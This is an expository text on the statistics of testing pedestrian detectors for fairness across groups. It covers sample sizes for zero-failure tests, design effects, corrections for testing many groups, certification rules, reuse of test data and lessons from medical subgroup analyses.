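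Suppose a detector misses one person in a test of 299 encounters. Its developer might want to extend the test to 473 encounters, since a test of that size allows one miss. Betschinske and colleagues explain that an ordinary significance test does not permit this, because the extension gives a bad detector another chance to pass by luck. With the extension, the chance that a detector with a 1% miss rate eventually passes rises from 5% to 7.6%. A further extension to 628 encounters after a second miss raises it to 9.3%.

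Testers who want to look at the results as they arrive can use a sequential test. The best-known version, by Abraham Wald, keeps a running score that compares how well two miss rates, such as 1% and 0.5%, explain the data. Each person the AI finds raises the score slightly, and each person it misses lowers the score a lot. The test ends when the score reaches a pass line or a fail line.

If the test allows a 5% risk of passing a detector with a 1% miss rate and a 10% risk of failing one with a 0.5% miss rate, a detector that misses nobody passes after 574 encounters, and each miss adds about 139 more. A detector with a 0.5% miss rate would need roughly 1,500 encounters on average, about 1,000 fewer than under the fixed plan. Betschinske and colleagues warn that the guarantee against passing a bad system holds only if neither miss rate in the comparison is above the limit. They found that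 an earlier proposal for driver-assistance systems broke this condition.

### Comparing two groups

A test of a performance floor involves one group at a time. A claim about disparity involves two miss rates, each with its own uncertainty, and the number of people needed depends mostly on the size of the gap. For two equally large groups with miss rates p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation for the number needed in each group is:

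n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

Here d is the difference that matters, a depends on the allowed false positive rate, and b depends on the power. At the 5% level, a is 1.96 for a two-sided test and 1.645 for a one-sided test. For 90% power, b is 1.28.

If one group has a miss rate of 2% and the other 4%, a two-sided test needs about 1,500 encounters per group to detect the difference.

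To show that one group is not meaningfully worse off than another, testers need a non-inferiority test. This is a one-sided equivalence test, in which the upper confidence bound on the difference in miss rates must be below a margin chosen beforehand. If the true miss rate is 2% in both groups and the margin is one percentage point, the test requires about 3,400 encounters per group at a one-sided 5% level. Halving the margin would quadruple that number to about 13,400.

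The two groups don't have to be the same size. Ordinary pedestrians are easy to find, and if testers have a very large sample of them, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the rarer group. About 1,700 encounters with wheelchair users would then be enough, half as many as before. The system would still not meet a 1% limit on misses, because its miss rate is 2% for both groups.

In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) used a formula of this kind in reverse to calculate the smallest gap an existing dataset could reliably detect. They simulated patients with 16 diseases and compared a prediction model's errors between groups defined by 15 characteristics, such as age and income. The gap between age groups averaged 11 percentage points but was not statistically significant for any disease. The smallest age group contained only about 30 people who had the disease, so the smallest gap the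 data could reliably detect was 33 points. For 12 of the 15 characteristics, the observed gap was too small for the data to reliably detect.

Roy and colleagues also stress that only people with the disease count when estimating how often a model misses it. Similarly, only encounters with wheelchair users count towards a detector's miss rate for wheelchair users, so hours of video of empty roads or other pedestrians don't improve the estimate.

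In very small groups, even the worst possible result can be inconclusive. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how extreme a result must be to count as evidence of bias in a group of a given size. The eight research detectors in the study by Li and colleagues missed 24% of adults on average. If a detector missed 24% of people in every group, it would still miss both people in a sample of two 5.8% of the time, so missing both would not be significant evidence of bias at the 5% level.

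### Why Wilson and colleagues asked for 16,000 people

Wilson and colleagues estimate that detecting a five-point gap would take about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people, far more than the formula for comparing two rates gives. If a detector missed 5% of one group and 10% of the other, testing about 580 people per group would give 90% power. Even for miss rates around 50%, where chance variation is greatest, a five-point gap would take only about 2,100 people per group.

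This is because Wilson and colleagues used a much more cautious bound. If k models are tested on n examples, the bound puts all their scores within ±√(ln(k/δ)/n) of the true values with probability at least 1 − δ. For one model and δ = 0.05, this is about √(3/n), so a score could be off by 17 points for the 100 darker-skinned people in their test set and by almost nine for the 387 lighter-skinned people.

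With 4,000 and 12,000 people, these margins shrink to 2.7 and 1.6 points, or 4.3 points together. If the true gap is five points, the lighter-skinned group will still score higher even if chance narrows the gap by the full 4.3 points. The bound must cover the worst case because it holds whatever the true scores are.

The calculation is best read as a rough warning that the test set was too small, because bounds of this type apply to averages over independent examples. The study's score, average precision, is not such an average because it depends on a whole ranked list of detections. In their paper on *meval*, a statistical toolbox for medical imaging, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) add that average precision also depends on how common positive cases are, so it can't be compared between groups where that differs. A miss rate at a fixed threshold avoids both problems.

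### What counts as an independent observation

A camera may record dozens of images of one person during an encounter, but these are not separate tests. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) explains that detection failures persist because they depend mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings. In one example, a detector follows a vehicle, loses it for three time steps and then finds it again.

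Statisticians measure this loss of information by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of images per person and r is the correlation between results for the same person. Each image counts as an independent observation if r is 0, but if r is 1, all images of a person give the same result, so images after the first add no information. Dividing the total number of images by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent observations that would provide the same information.

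Suppose testers record 100 wheelchair users in 30 frames each, and r is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration. The design effect is 15.5, so the 3,000 frames carry about as much information as 194 independent ones. If the detector misses nobody, a tester who treats the frames as independent will report an upper bound of 0.1%. Using the effective sample size of 194 gives an upper bound of 1.5%, above the 1% limit.

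A faster camera would hardly help, because each person provides the equivalent of at most 1/r independent observations, however many frames the testers collect. With r = 0.5, the limit is two per person, so 100 people provide the equivalent of at most 200 independent observations.

Counting each encounter once removes the problem of repeated frames, but the same volunteers may still take part in many encounters. An unusual wheelchair that confuses the detector one day will probably confuse it again the next. The table shows how many independent encounters 3,000 encounters are equivalent to if, again for illustration, the correlation between encounters with the same person is 0.1.

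| Volunteers | Encounters per volunteer | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 97 |
| 100 | 30 | 769 |
| 300 | 10 | 1,579 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 2,500 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 |

Ten volunteers who each cross the road 300 times provide less information than 100 people who each cross once. Adding people therefore helps much more than repeating runs with the same people. To match 2,546 independent encounters, testers would need about 480 volunteers with ten encounters each, or about 1,020 with three each.

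These calculations depend on r, which nobody knows beforehand, and a test without misses provides no information about it. If a detector makes 17 misses, testers can check whether they involve 17 different people or the same two people repeatedly. When testers have no good estimate of r, the safest choice is to count each person once.

Medical datasets have the same problem. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) describes a comparison by race based on 43 hospital stays in one group and 31 in the other, all followed by readmission, which came from only 38 and 24 patients. The audit required at least 30 such cases per group, and the smaller group qualified only because the rule counted stays rather than patients. The study also reran models under different numerical settings to see whether the fairness verdicts changed. Six of the 17 verdicts whose confidence interval included the pass mark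 changed, while none of the 43 clearer ones did. The verdict on a detector whose upper bound is just below the limit may also change with these settings, so testers should run the software exactly as the vehicle will run it.

### Shared places and weather

Encounters with different people at the same crossing on the same evening can also be correlated, because low sun or a dirty lens may cause several misses in a row. Testers who record 300 wheelchair users outside one hospital will learn a lot about that street but little about others.

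In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) tested whether a filter could keep the share of false detections from lidar car detectors below a limit when conditions changed. The zero-failure rule applies to these false alarms just as it does to misses. When Patel and Jung treated each frame as independent, 168 of their 240 comparisons gave a definite answer. When they treated each continuous recording as one observation, only five did, all for a lenient limit of 10%.

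One of their datasets had 6,019 frames from only 150 recordings of about 20 seconds each. If each recording counts as one test, the dataset falls short of the 299 that the zero-failure rule requires for a 1% limit. Even 150 may be too high a count, because some recordings came from the same drive and shared its weather. Patel and Jung conclude that each recording should count as one test unless someone has shown that the frames are independent.

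For pedestrians, counting each recording as one observation may be too strict if the recording includes several very different people. A reasonable compromise is to record few encounters per site and day, spread them over many sites, and estimate how similar results from the same site are. The design effect formula then applies again, with m as the number of encounters per site.

Testing in different weather also matters because miss rates may differ between conditions. Patel and Jung found that a filter chosen in clear weather let through about 9% false detections there and 17% in rain. The rain data came from just 24 recordings, which also differed in location and traffic, so rain may not be the cause of the difference.

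A group's overall miss rate depends on the mix of conditions in the test. A detector that misses 0.3% of wheelchair users by day and 2% at night would have an overall miss rate of 0.47%, well under the limit, if 10% of the encounters took place at night, but 1.15% if half did. Testers need to set this mix before they start, based on when and where people in the group travel. If the limit must hold in each condition, they need a full quota of encounters for each one, so a plan for day and night takes 5,092 encounters per group instead of 2,546.

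Chen and colleagues, writing about medical devices, warn against randomly splitting one dataset into a training set and a test set, a shortcut that is also common in computer vision. The test data then resemble the training data too closely, and the system performs better in the test than it will in a new place. They recommend test data from several sites, with as little overlap as possible with the training data in location and time.

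They also warn about discarding poor-quality recordings, because these may be the difficult cases. They recommend repeating the analysis with every discarded case counted as a failure. A zero-failure plan would then fail if even one blurred recording had been discarded. Under the plan that allows 17 misses, a detector that misses 0.5% of cases would average about 13, which leaves room for only about four discards.

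### Finding enough people

Suppose a group makes up 0.1% of pedestrians. Testers who sample pedestrians at random would need, on average, 1,000 people to find one member of the group and 299,000 to fill the smallest quota of 299. To be 95% sure of filling it, they would need to sample about 328,000. The quota of 2,546 would take about 2.5 million pedestrians on average, and testers would also have to identify which of them belong to the group.

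Deliberate recruitment reduces this to 2,546 encounters. The general term is oversampling, which means including more of a group than its share of the population. For Sutariya and Petersen's test set of chest X-rays, they aimed for 35 positive examples of each of 11 diagnostic labels in each of five racial groups, although some combinations did not have that many. They also kept only one image per patient. For the 20-group example, recruitment would take about 51,000 encounters if no one counted towards two groups, and overlapping groups would reduce that number. (This does not yet allow for the effects of running 20 tests at once.)

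Oversampling a group distorts the average miss rate over everyone, but the group's own miss rate stays undistorted as long as the recruited people are typical of the group. If 5% of test encounters involve wheelchair users but only 0.1% of real ones do, the overall miss rate in the test will be wrong unless the testers weight each group by its share of real encounters.

The harder problem is realism. Volunteers know that a car is coming and may move more carefully than usual, or look straight at it. They are likely to be fit enough, and have enough free time, to spend a day at a test site, and they may all use similar wheelchairs. They will probably cross in good weather, in an open space, without the parked cars and crowds that hide people on a real street. These differences could make the detector look better than it is. Testers also can't ethically send children into the path of a moving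 car. They can use child-sized dummies, or have a human drive past real children while the detector runs without controlling the car. But runs with the same dummy are correlated, so testers would learn little from 300 of them about children who look different.

Weighting can correct some of the distortion. Suppose half of the recruited encounters take place at night but only 10% of real ones do. Testers can give each night result a weight of 0.2 and each day result a weight of 1.8. However, this makes the estimate less precise. If the miss rates by day and night are similar, 2,546 weighted encounters give only about as much precision as 1,550 unweighted ones.

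Weighting also works only for differences that testers have measured, and a volunteer's caution is harder to record than the time of day. Betschinske and colleagues discuss weighting, under the name importance sampling, as a way to correct road tests on deliberately difficult routes. They found no published road test that had used it, and they doubt that anyone can yet describe real routes well enough to calculate the weights.

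A compromise is to record ordinary traffic where the group is common. If 2% of the pedestrians near a rehabilitation clinic use wheelchairs, testers need to record about 15,000 pedestrians, instead of 299,000, to include 299 wheelchair users. The wheelchair users behave naturally, but the streets around a clinic may have lower kerbs, slower traffic and better crossings than the rest of the city. Similarly, children near a school may walk in groups or cross with an adult more often than children elsewhere.

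Testers could fill most of the quota by recruiting people, then check whether the results carry over using a smaller sample of ordinary encounters from across the city. A hundred such encounters without a miss would rule out miss rates above about 3%. A sample of that size is too small to show that the detector meets a 1% limit, but it could reveal a detector that works well on the test site but badly on the street.

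## What changes when many groups are tested at once?

When 20 groups are tested, any of the 20 results could be misleading by chance, but whether testers should correct for this depends on what they want to claim. If they are searching for groups that a detector serves badly, some of the differences they find will be due to chance, so they need stricter statistical thresholds. If they will certify the detector only when every group passes, they need no correction, although a good detector will often fail unless they test many more people. They also need a correction if they certify the detector for whichever groups pass, or keep retesting until it passes.

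### Searching for disparities

Suppose a detector has the same miss rate in all 20 groups, and testers check each group for a difference at the 5% level. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding no difference. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 are correct is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so there is a 64% chance that at least one test shows a difference that doesn't exist. Statisticians call this problem multiplicity.

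Testers can limit the problems of testing many groups at once by making fewer comparisons. Comparing every group with every other takes 190 tests for 20 groups. Sutariya and Petersen compare each group only with its opposite, which takes 20. Their definition of "opposite" is unusual, because they compare women under 25 with men aged 25 or over and leave out younger men and older women.

The usual corrections apply to the p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the true rates were equal. The standard threshold is 0.05.

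The Bonferroni method divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of 20 tests needs a p-value of 0.05/20 = 0.0025 or less. The chance of at least one false alarm, called the family-wise error rate, can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it stays at or below 5% however the tests are related.

A strict correction for multiple tests lowers power, which makes it easier to overlook a group in danger. With about 1,500 encounters per group, a single test has a 90% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 2% and 4%. If the correction lowers the significance threshold to 0.0025, that chance falls to about 59%.

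Holm's procedure controls the same error rate but is never less powerful. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes it in guidance for drug developers, *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022). With m tests:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), the next with 0.05/(m − 2), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value that misses its threshold. Everything before it is significant, and nothing after it is.

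Holm's procedure can loosen its thresholds and still keep the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. Suppose k of the m differences are not real. Before its first false alarm, the procedure can have passed at most the m − k real differences, so the threshold at that point is no looser than 0.05/k. The chance that any of the k false differences has a p-value below 0.05/k is at most k × 0.05/k, which is 5%.

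The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead controls the false discovery rate, the average share of false alarms among the differences that testers flag. It also sorts the p-values, but compares the one at rank i with 0.05 × i/m. Testers find the largest p-value that meets its threshold and flag it and all the smaller ones, even those that missed their own thresholds. When there are no real differences, any flag is false, so the procedure also keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%. When there are many real differences, it allows a few false alarms among the flagged differences.

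Recent work on fairness auditing uses the same idea. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) limits the average share of false flags and can be set to flag only groups whose disparity exceeds a stated tolerance, to avoid flagging trivial differences. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) combined several such tests with Benjamini-Hochberg and simulated 1,000 observations across 26 groups, about 38 per group. With its main method, the share of false flags came close to the nominal level as the true disparity approached the tolerance.

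Benjamini-Hochberg seems the better choice for an internal search, where a false flag leads to one more round of testing and a missed disparity may lead to a death. Holm is safer for anyone who intends to make a public accusation about a particular product.

### Correcting the comparison of eight detectors

Li and colleagues compared eight detectors by age, gender and skin tone, making 24 tests, each at the usual 5% threshold. Applying their two-proportion z-test to their published miss rates and group sizes gives 14 significant results: eight for age, three for gender and three for skin tone.

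The table ranks the results by p-value. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/24 = 0.0021 throughout.

| Rank | Comparison | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | Age, all eight detectors | under 0.000000001 | 0.0021–0.0029 | 0.0021–0.017 |
| 9 | Gender, RetinaNet | 0.0002 | 0.0031 | 0.019 |
| 10 | Skin tone, RetinaNet | 0.0002 | 0.0033 | 0.021 |
| 11 | Skin tone, Faster R-CNN | 0.0040 | 0.0036 | 0.023 |
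| 12 | Gender, ALFNet | 0.0057 | 0.0038 | 0.025 |
| 13 | Skin tone, Cascade R-CNN | 0.011 | 0.0042 | 0.027 |
| 14 | Gender, CSP | 0.019 | 0.0045 | 0.029 |
| 15 | Skin tone, CSP | 0.084 | 0.0050 | 0.031 |

Bonferroni and Holm both keep the first ten results significant, including one of the three skin-tone differences. Holm stops at the Faster R-CNN result, which narrowly misses its threshold. Benjamini-Hochberg keeps all 14. The age results are strong enough to stay significant under all three corrections.

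The skin-tone and gender results also depend on which tests are grouped as one family. If the eight skin-tone tests form their own family, the Bonferroni threshold rises to 0.00625, and Faster R-CNN's difference is also significant. If the eight gender tests form their own family, CSP's result is no longer significant under Benjamini-Hochberg, because its p-value of 0.0193 is just above the new threshold of 0.0188. It is significant among all 24 tests only because the eight age results have very small p-values, which raises the thresholds for the results ranked after them. The data can't determine which family is right, so testers have to choose it before they see the results.

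The 24 tests are not independent, because all eight detectors were tested on the same people. The guarantees of Bonferroni and Holm still hold. Benjamini-Hochberg's guarantee covers independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence. A stricter version that covers any dependence divides each threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/24, or about 3.8. It keeps 12 results, including two of the three for skin tone.

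The three skin-tone results are also weaker evidence together than they appear, because they all depend on the same 789 darker-skinned people, of whom each detector missed between 24 and 35. The three detectors, RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, also use the same type of pretrained network to extract features from images, and none of the other five detectors uses it. The three results may therefore be closer to one finding than to three independent ones. None of these corrections can show whether the three detectors missed lighter-skinned people more often simply because those people stood farther from the camera.

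### Certifying every group

In the 20-group example, certifying the detector means making a single claim, that its miss rate is below 1% in every group. The detector is certified only if it passes all 20 tests. Statisticians call this rule an intersection-union test.

Berger's 1980 report *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, which became a journal article in 1982, analysed the rule for buyers of manufactured goods. Berger's example is upholstery fabric, which has to meet separate standards for strength, colourfastness, flammability and other properties. A buyer doesn't want strong fabric that burns easily, so the fabric has to pass every test.

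Each group's test can use the full 5%, with no correction, and the chance of falsely certifying the detector still stays at or below 5%. The proof takes three steps:

1. Suppose the detector is unsafe for at least one group, say wheelchair users.
2. To be certified, it must pass all 20 tests, so it must pass the one for wheelchair users.
3. An unsafe detector passes that test at most 5% of the time, so it passes all 20 at most 5% of the time.

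The argument does not require independent tests, so the groups can overlap. It also holds for 200 groups. Testing many groups is a problem in a search because any one of the 20 tests can produce a false alarm. Here, a lucky pass in one group cannot lead to certification if any other group fails.

Berger also shows that the risk of false certification is greatest when the detector is exactly at the limit for one group and extremely good for all the others. It is then almost certain to pass every test but one, so the chance of false certification is close to 5%. If it is exactly at the limit for two groups and the tests are independent, the chance is at most 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%.

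Letting a manufacturer use looser tests because of that second figure would weaken the protection for each group. With two groups, allowing each test a 22% error rate would bring the product of the two rates back to about 5%, but a detector that was excellent for adults and exactly at the limit for children would then pass 22% of the time. The FDA considered a much milder version of this change for drug trials, raising each test's error rate from 5% to 6% or 7%, and called it unacceptable.

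### What it costs to require 20 passes

A good detector can easily fail a rule that requires it to pass in every group. If it has a 90% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, it has only a 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% chance of passing them all. To have a 90% chance of passing all 20, it needs about a 99.5% chance in each group.

For a detector with the same true miss rate in every group, the smallest plans for a 1% limit are:

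| True miss rate | Encounters per group for a 90% chance of passing one test | Encounters per group for a 90% chance of passing all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2,546 (up to 17 misses) | about 4,975 (up to 38 misses) |
| 0.2% | 773 (up to 3 misses) | about 1,440 (up to 8 misses) |

Requiring a pass in all 20 groups roughly doubles the sample needed in each one. For the detector with a 0.5% miss rate, the total for 20 separate groups rises from about 51,000 encounters to almost 100,000. If the groups overlap, their results tend to agree, which raises the chance of passing all 20.

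As with a single group, improving the detector may save more work than running a longer test, and the effort should go to the groups it misses most often. Suppose testers use the plan with 2,546 encounters, and the detector misses 0.2% of people in 17 groups and 0.5% in the other three. It passes all 20 tests about 74% of the time, and almost every failure comes from the three groups with the higher miss rate.

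The same arithmetic applies when a drug must succeed on several measures at once, which the FDA calls co-primary endpoints. A migraine drug, for example, may have to relieve both pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea. A combination vaccine has to work against each disease it targets. The FDA's guidance requires no correction in these cases, for the reason Berger gives. The agency also warns that two independent endpoints with 80% power each give only 64% power together, and suggests about 90% for each.

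The FDA advises drug developers to think carefully before using more than two co-primary endpoints, because doing so reduces statistical power. That advice does not carry over well to testing vehicles for pedestrian safety, because a trial's designers can often choose which symptoms define success, while a vehicle will encounter all 20 groups of pedestrians whether or not anyone tests them. Removing a group from the test makes it easier to pass but does not make that group safer.

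Drug trials can also combine several outcomes, such as heart attack, stroke and death, into one composite endpoint. The guidance warns that a composite can look favourable while the most serious component gets worse. Similarly, an overall miss rate for all pedestrians can look favourable while the rate for one group gets worse.

### Certifying only the groups that pass

Suppose instead that a manufacturer tests 20 groups and announces that the system is "certified for" whichever ones pass. The manufacturer is making 20 separate claims, any of which can be false. If the detector is exactly at the limit in every group, the chance of at least one false certification can be as high as 64%, just as in a search for disparities. The FDA likewise requires a correction when success on any one of several endpoints is enough to call a drug effective.

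With Bonferroni, each group would have to pass at the 0.25% level. A test that allows no misses would then require 597 encounters instead of 299. For a detector with a 0.5% miss rate to have a 90% chance of passing in a given group, testers would need about 5,100 encounters in that group, again about twice as many as before.

Even a correct list of this kind is of limited use for a vehicle. Doctors can limit a drug to the patients it works for, but a car certified for 17 groups out of 20 will still meet people from the other three. A manufacturer could keep the car off some roads or stop it driving at certain hours, but it would have to show that people from the uncertified groups are absent where and when the car still drives.

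A rule that requires a detector to pass for only 19 of 20 groups has a worse problem than one that requires all 20, because a detector that misses every wheelchair user could pass it.

### Retesting until the detector passes

The three-step proof assumes that each group gets one test. Retesting a failed detector on new people raises the risk of false certification, just as extending a test does. A detector exactly at the limit in one group has up to a 10% chance of passing that group's test at least once in two attempts, 23% in five and 40% in ten.

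Testers can allow retests by deciding beforehand how to divide the 5%. They might give 2.5% to the first attempt, 1.25% to the second, 0.625% to the third, and so on. These shares never total more than 5%, however many attempts there are. With no misses allowed, the first three attempts would require 368, 437 and 505 encounters.

Developers will usually change the software between attempts, but the retest still has to count as another attempt because the change may not have fixed the problem. The retest also has to cover all 20 groups, because more training on wheelchair users could make the detector worse at finding children, and children's results from the old version would not show this.

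### New releases and old test sets

Recruiting thousands of people for every software release is expensive, so developers may want to reuse the same recordings. But they then risk gradually adapting the software to those recordings. If they see which wheelchair users the detector missed and train it on similar images, it may pass the next test without having improved for people who aren't in the recordings.

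Hiding the recordings helps but does not solve the problem. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) simulated a developer who learned only whether each update passed. The simulation started with the best possible prediction model, so every update made it worse. The developer tried 50 updates on the same 100 test cases and, whenever one passed, pushed the model further in the same direction. Each test had a 10% error rate, with no correction for repeated testing. In 75% of runs, at least one inferior update passed. By the end, the tests indicated that the model's accuracy score had risen by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

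This simulated developer was trying to exploit the test. The study, whose co-authors include FDA scientists, also describes a correction that works even against such a developer. If each test reports only pass or fail, the first release is a single version, the second can be one of two (depending on the first result), the third one of four, and so on. Ten releases give 1,023 possible versions, and a Bonferroni correction for all of them keeps the family-wise error rate at 5%.

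Even with this correction, a test that allows no misses would need only 988 encounters per group, because the requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of versions. If testing stops at the first pass, there are only ten possible versions and 528 encounters are enough. However, a detector with a 0.5% miss rate would find all 988 people less than 1% of the time, so a practical plan would have to allow misses and use thousands more encounters.

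Feng and colleagues recover some of the lost power by recycling the error allowance. When an update passes, later tests inherit its share. In a second simulation, with 15 mostly useful updates and 800 test cases, an average of two updates passed under plain Bonferroni and 4.5 passed with recycling. Five or more passed under methods that also used the similarity between successive versions.

Fresh test data for every release would prevent this kind of adaptation, but a series of releases can still get worse if testers compare each one only with its predecessor. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) call this "bio-creep", a term from drug trials, in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. If each release may be up to half a percentage point worse than the last, then after ten releases the system may be up to five points worse than the original.

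In their simulation, each update lost 2.5 points on one of two accuracy measures and gained 1.25 on the other, and the two measures switched places with each update. Every update stayed within the five-point margin, but the approved model ended up clearly worse on both measures. Requiring each update to be acceptable compared with every earlier approved version prevented this decline.

A fixed performance floor also stops a detector from gradually getting worse until it falls below the floor, since the floor doesn't move. But it would allow the miss rate for children to rise from 0.1% to 0.9% over several releases. Testers who want to preserve past improvements also need to compare new releases with old ones.

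Errors accumulate across releases even when the floor is fixed and each test uses new people. If a vehicle gets monthly updates for ten years and every release is exactly at the limit for one group, a 5% error rate would lead to about six false certifications in 120 releases. Spreading a single 5% allowance over all 120 would make good updates very hard to approve. Feng, Emerson and Simon suggest limiting errors within a moving window of recent releases, which seems a reasonable compromise for software that changes often.

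### Why the worst group looks worse than it is

Reports on fairness often give the gap between the best and worst groups. Suppose a detector misses exactly 1% of people in each of 20 groups, and testers record 500 encounters per group. On average, the worst group will have a measured miss rate of about 1.9% and the best about 0.3%, a gap of 1.6 points due entirely to chance. With 5,000 encounters per group, the gap shrinks to about half a point.

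*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) found this upward bias in all the common summaries of group differences it examined, including the largest gap, the largest ratio and the average deviation. In simulations of 5,000 people split evenly into between five and 150 groups, the bias grew with the number of groups. A model could therefore seem more unfair by language than by age merely because there were 40 language groups and 15 age groups.

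The variance between groups is the easiest summary to correct:

average observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance

Testers can estimate the sampling variance in each group's rate, which is the variation due to chance, and subtract it. Getting a confidence interval is harder. A common method, the bootstrap, repeatedly draws new samples from the test data and recalculates the result. But resampling adds about as much chance variation as the observed rates already contain, so testers have to subtract roughly twice the sampling variance.

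Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people in which every group had the same true accuracy, so the true variance between groups was zero. Bootstrap intervals meant to include the true variance 95% of the time never included it in 1,000 runs, even when they subtracted the sampling variance once. With the double correction, 99.7% of the intervals included it.

They then applied the method to a model that predicts income from American census data. Based on the uncorrected intervals, the share of high earners the model correctly identified appeared to vary by race and age. The corrected intervals included zero, so the result is inconclusive. The smallest age group made up only 0.1% of the test data.

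*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* notes that ignoring statistical uncertainty can hide real harm, since testers may overlook a small but significant disparity in a large group. One remedy is to report simultaneous bounds, a set of limits that all hold at once with 95% confidence. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes a bootstrap method by Cherian and Candès for computing such bounds across many groups.

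If a detector misses nobody in 500 encounters with one group, the ordinary upper bound on its miss rate is 0.6%. If testers want 20 such bounds to hold together, a Bonferroni correction raises each one to 1.2%. Anyone who looks through all 20 results and then quotes the most striking one should use the wider bound. A rule that requires every group to pass can use the ordinary bound, because testers cannot choose which results to count under that rule.

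## What do medical trials teach about planning subgroup analyses?

Medical researchers distrust differences between groups of patients because so many have turned out to be due to chance. They now name a few groups in advance, test the difference between groups directly and report every analysis. These practices also apply to pedestrian detection. Medical researchers usually presume, too, that a treatment works about equally well for everyone, but that presumption shouldn't be made for detectors, because it would let a detector pass even for groups on which nobody has enough data.

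### Aspirin and star signs

The best-known warning comes from *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* (ISIS-2 Collaborative Group, 1988). The trial randomly assigned 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks to a month of aspirin or dummy tablets. (It also tested streptokinase, a drug that dissolves clots.) Within five weeks, 9.4% of the aspirin patients had died of vascular causes such as heart attacks and strokes, compared with 11.8% of those given dummy tablets. Aspirin cut the odds of death by 23%, a larger difference than chance could plausibly explain.

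The investigators then divided the patients by star sign. Aspirin seemed to raise the odds of death by 9% among Geminis and Libras and lower them by 28% among everyone else. EBCTCG's *Three examples, one hypothetical and two real, of apparent "interactions"*, a table from an Oxford group that pools cancer trials, lists 150 deaths among Geminis and Libras on aspirin and 147 among those on placebo. The table also covers an earlier heart trial, ISIS-1, in which the drug atenolol cut deaths on the first two days by 71% among Leos and had no significant effect in any other single sign. Over the first week, only Scorpios benefited significantly.

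Doctors might well withhold a drug from older patients on evidence they would consider too weak to justify withholding aspirin from Libras. GISSI, a trial of streptokinase, found a clear benefit overall but no significant benefit in patients over 65 or in those who arrived more than six hours after their pain began. ISIS-2 later confirmed that such patients do benefit. The ISIS-2 report estimated that failing to use aspirin and streptokinase where they work could lead to about 50 extra deaths per thousand patients, whereas giving streptokinase where it can't help might cause one or two. It concluded that when a group's result is odd, the best estimate for that group should depend more on the overall result than on the group's own data.

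### Testing the difference directly

A common mistake is to test the treatment separately in each group and compare which results are statistically significant. EBCTCG's hypothetical example divides 2,000 patients by whether they were born on an odd or even date. Among those born on odd dates, 22 of 500 treated patients die, compared with 38 of 500 untreated patients, and the difference is significant. Among those born on even dates, 18 of 500 treated patients and 22 of 500 untreated patients die, and the difference is not significant. The treatment therefore seems to work only for people born on odd dates.

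An interaction test asks instead whether the two effects differ from each other. It divides the difference between them by its standard error (the typical size of its chance variation):

z = (d₁ − d₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the effects in the two groups. The treatment lowers the death rate by 3.2 percentage points in one group and 0.8 in the other. The difference is 2.4 points, with a standard error of 1.9, so z is about 1.2 and the p-value is about 0.22. The data give no good reason to think that the treatment's effect depends on a patient's birthday.

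Brookes, Whitley and colleagues (2001), in *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials*, measured how often testing each subgroup separately misleads. They simulated trials in which a treatment worked equally well in two groups of equal size, with 80% power to detect the overall effect. When the overall result was significant, separate tests found a significant benefit in only one group about 57% of the time. Interaction tests wrongly found a difference between the groups about 5% of the time, which is the expected rate.

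An interaction test can still mislead when the subgroups are chosen after seeing the data. Applied to the star signs in ISIS-2, it gives a p-value below 0.01. But there are 66 ways to choose two signs out of 12, so picking the worst pair amounts to running 66 tests. A Bonferroni correction for 66 tests lowers the significance threshold to 0.0008, which the star-sign result does not meet.

### Naming groups in advance

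Wang, Lagakos and colleagues (2007), in *Statistics in Medicine — Reporting of Subgroup Analyses in Clinical Trials*, set out rules for the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They call an analysis prespecified only if the investigators documented the outcome, the patient characteristic and the statistical method before examining any data. They ask authors to report how many analyses they planned, how many they added later, and the estimated effect in each group with its confidence interval. They also warn that planning dozens of analyses doesn't make them safe, because running many tests raises the chance of a false positive even when all of them were planned.

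ISIS-2 also found a credible difference between subgroups. Animal experiments had suggested that dissolving a clot helps only if doctors act quickly, so the protocol's most important secondary analysis was of the delay before treatment. Streptokinase cut the odds of death by 35% in patients treated within four hours and by 17% in those treated later. The investigators again found a larger benefit from early treatment when they pooled six trials.

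Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020), in *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses*, turned such considerations into a checklist called ICEMAN. For a single trial, its users answer five questions:

1. Did the investigators correctly predict the direction of the difference?
2. Does earlier evidence support it?
3. Does an interaction test suggest that chance is an unlikely explanation?
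4. Did the investigators test only a few characteristics, or allow for the number they tested?
5. If the characteristic is continuous, such as age, did they avoid arbitrary cut-offs?

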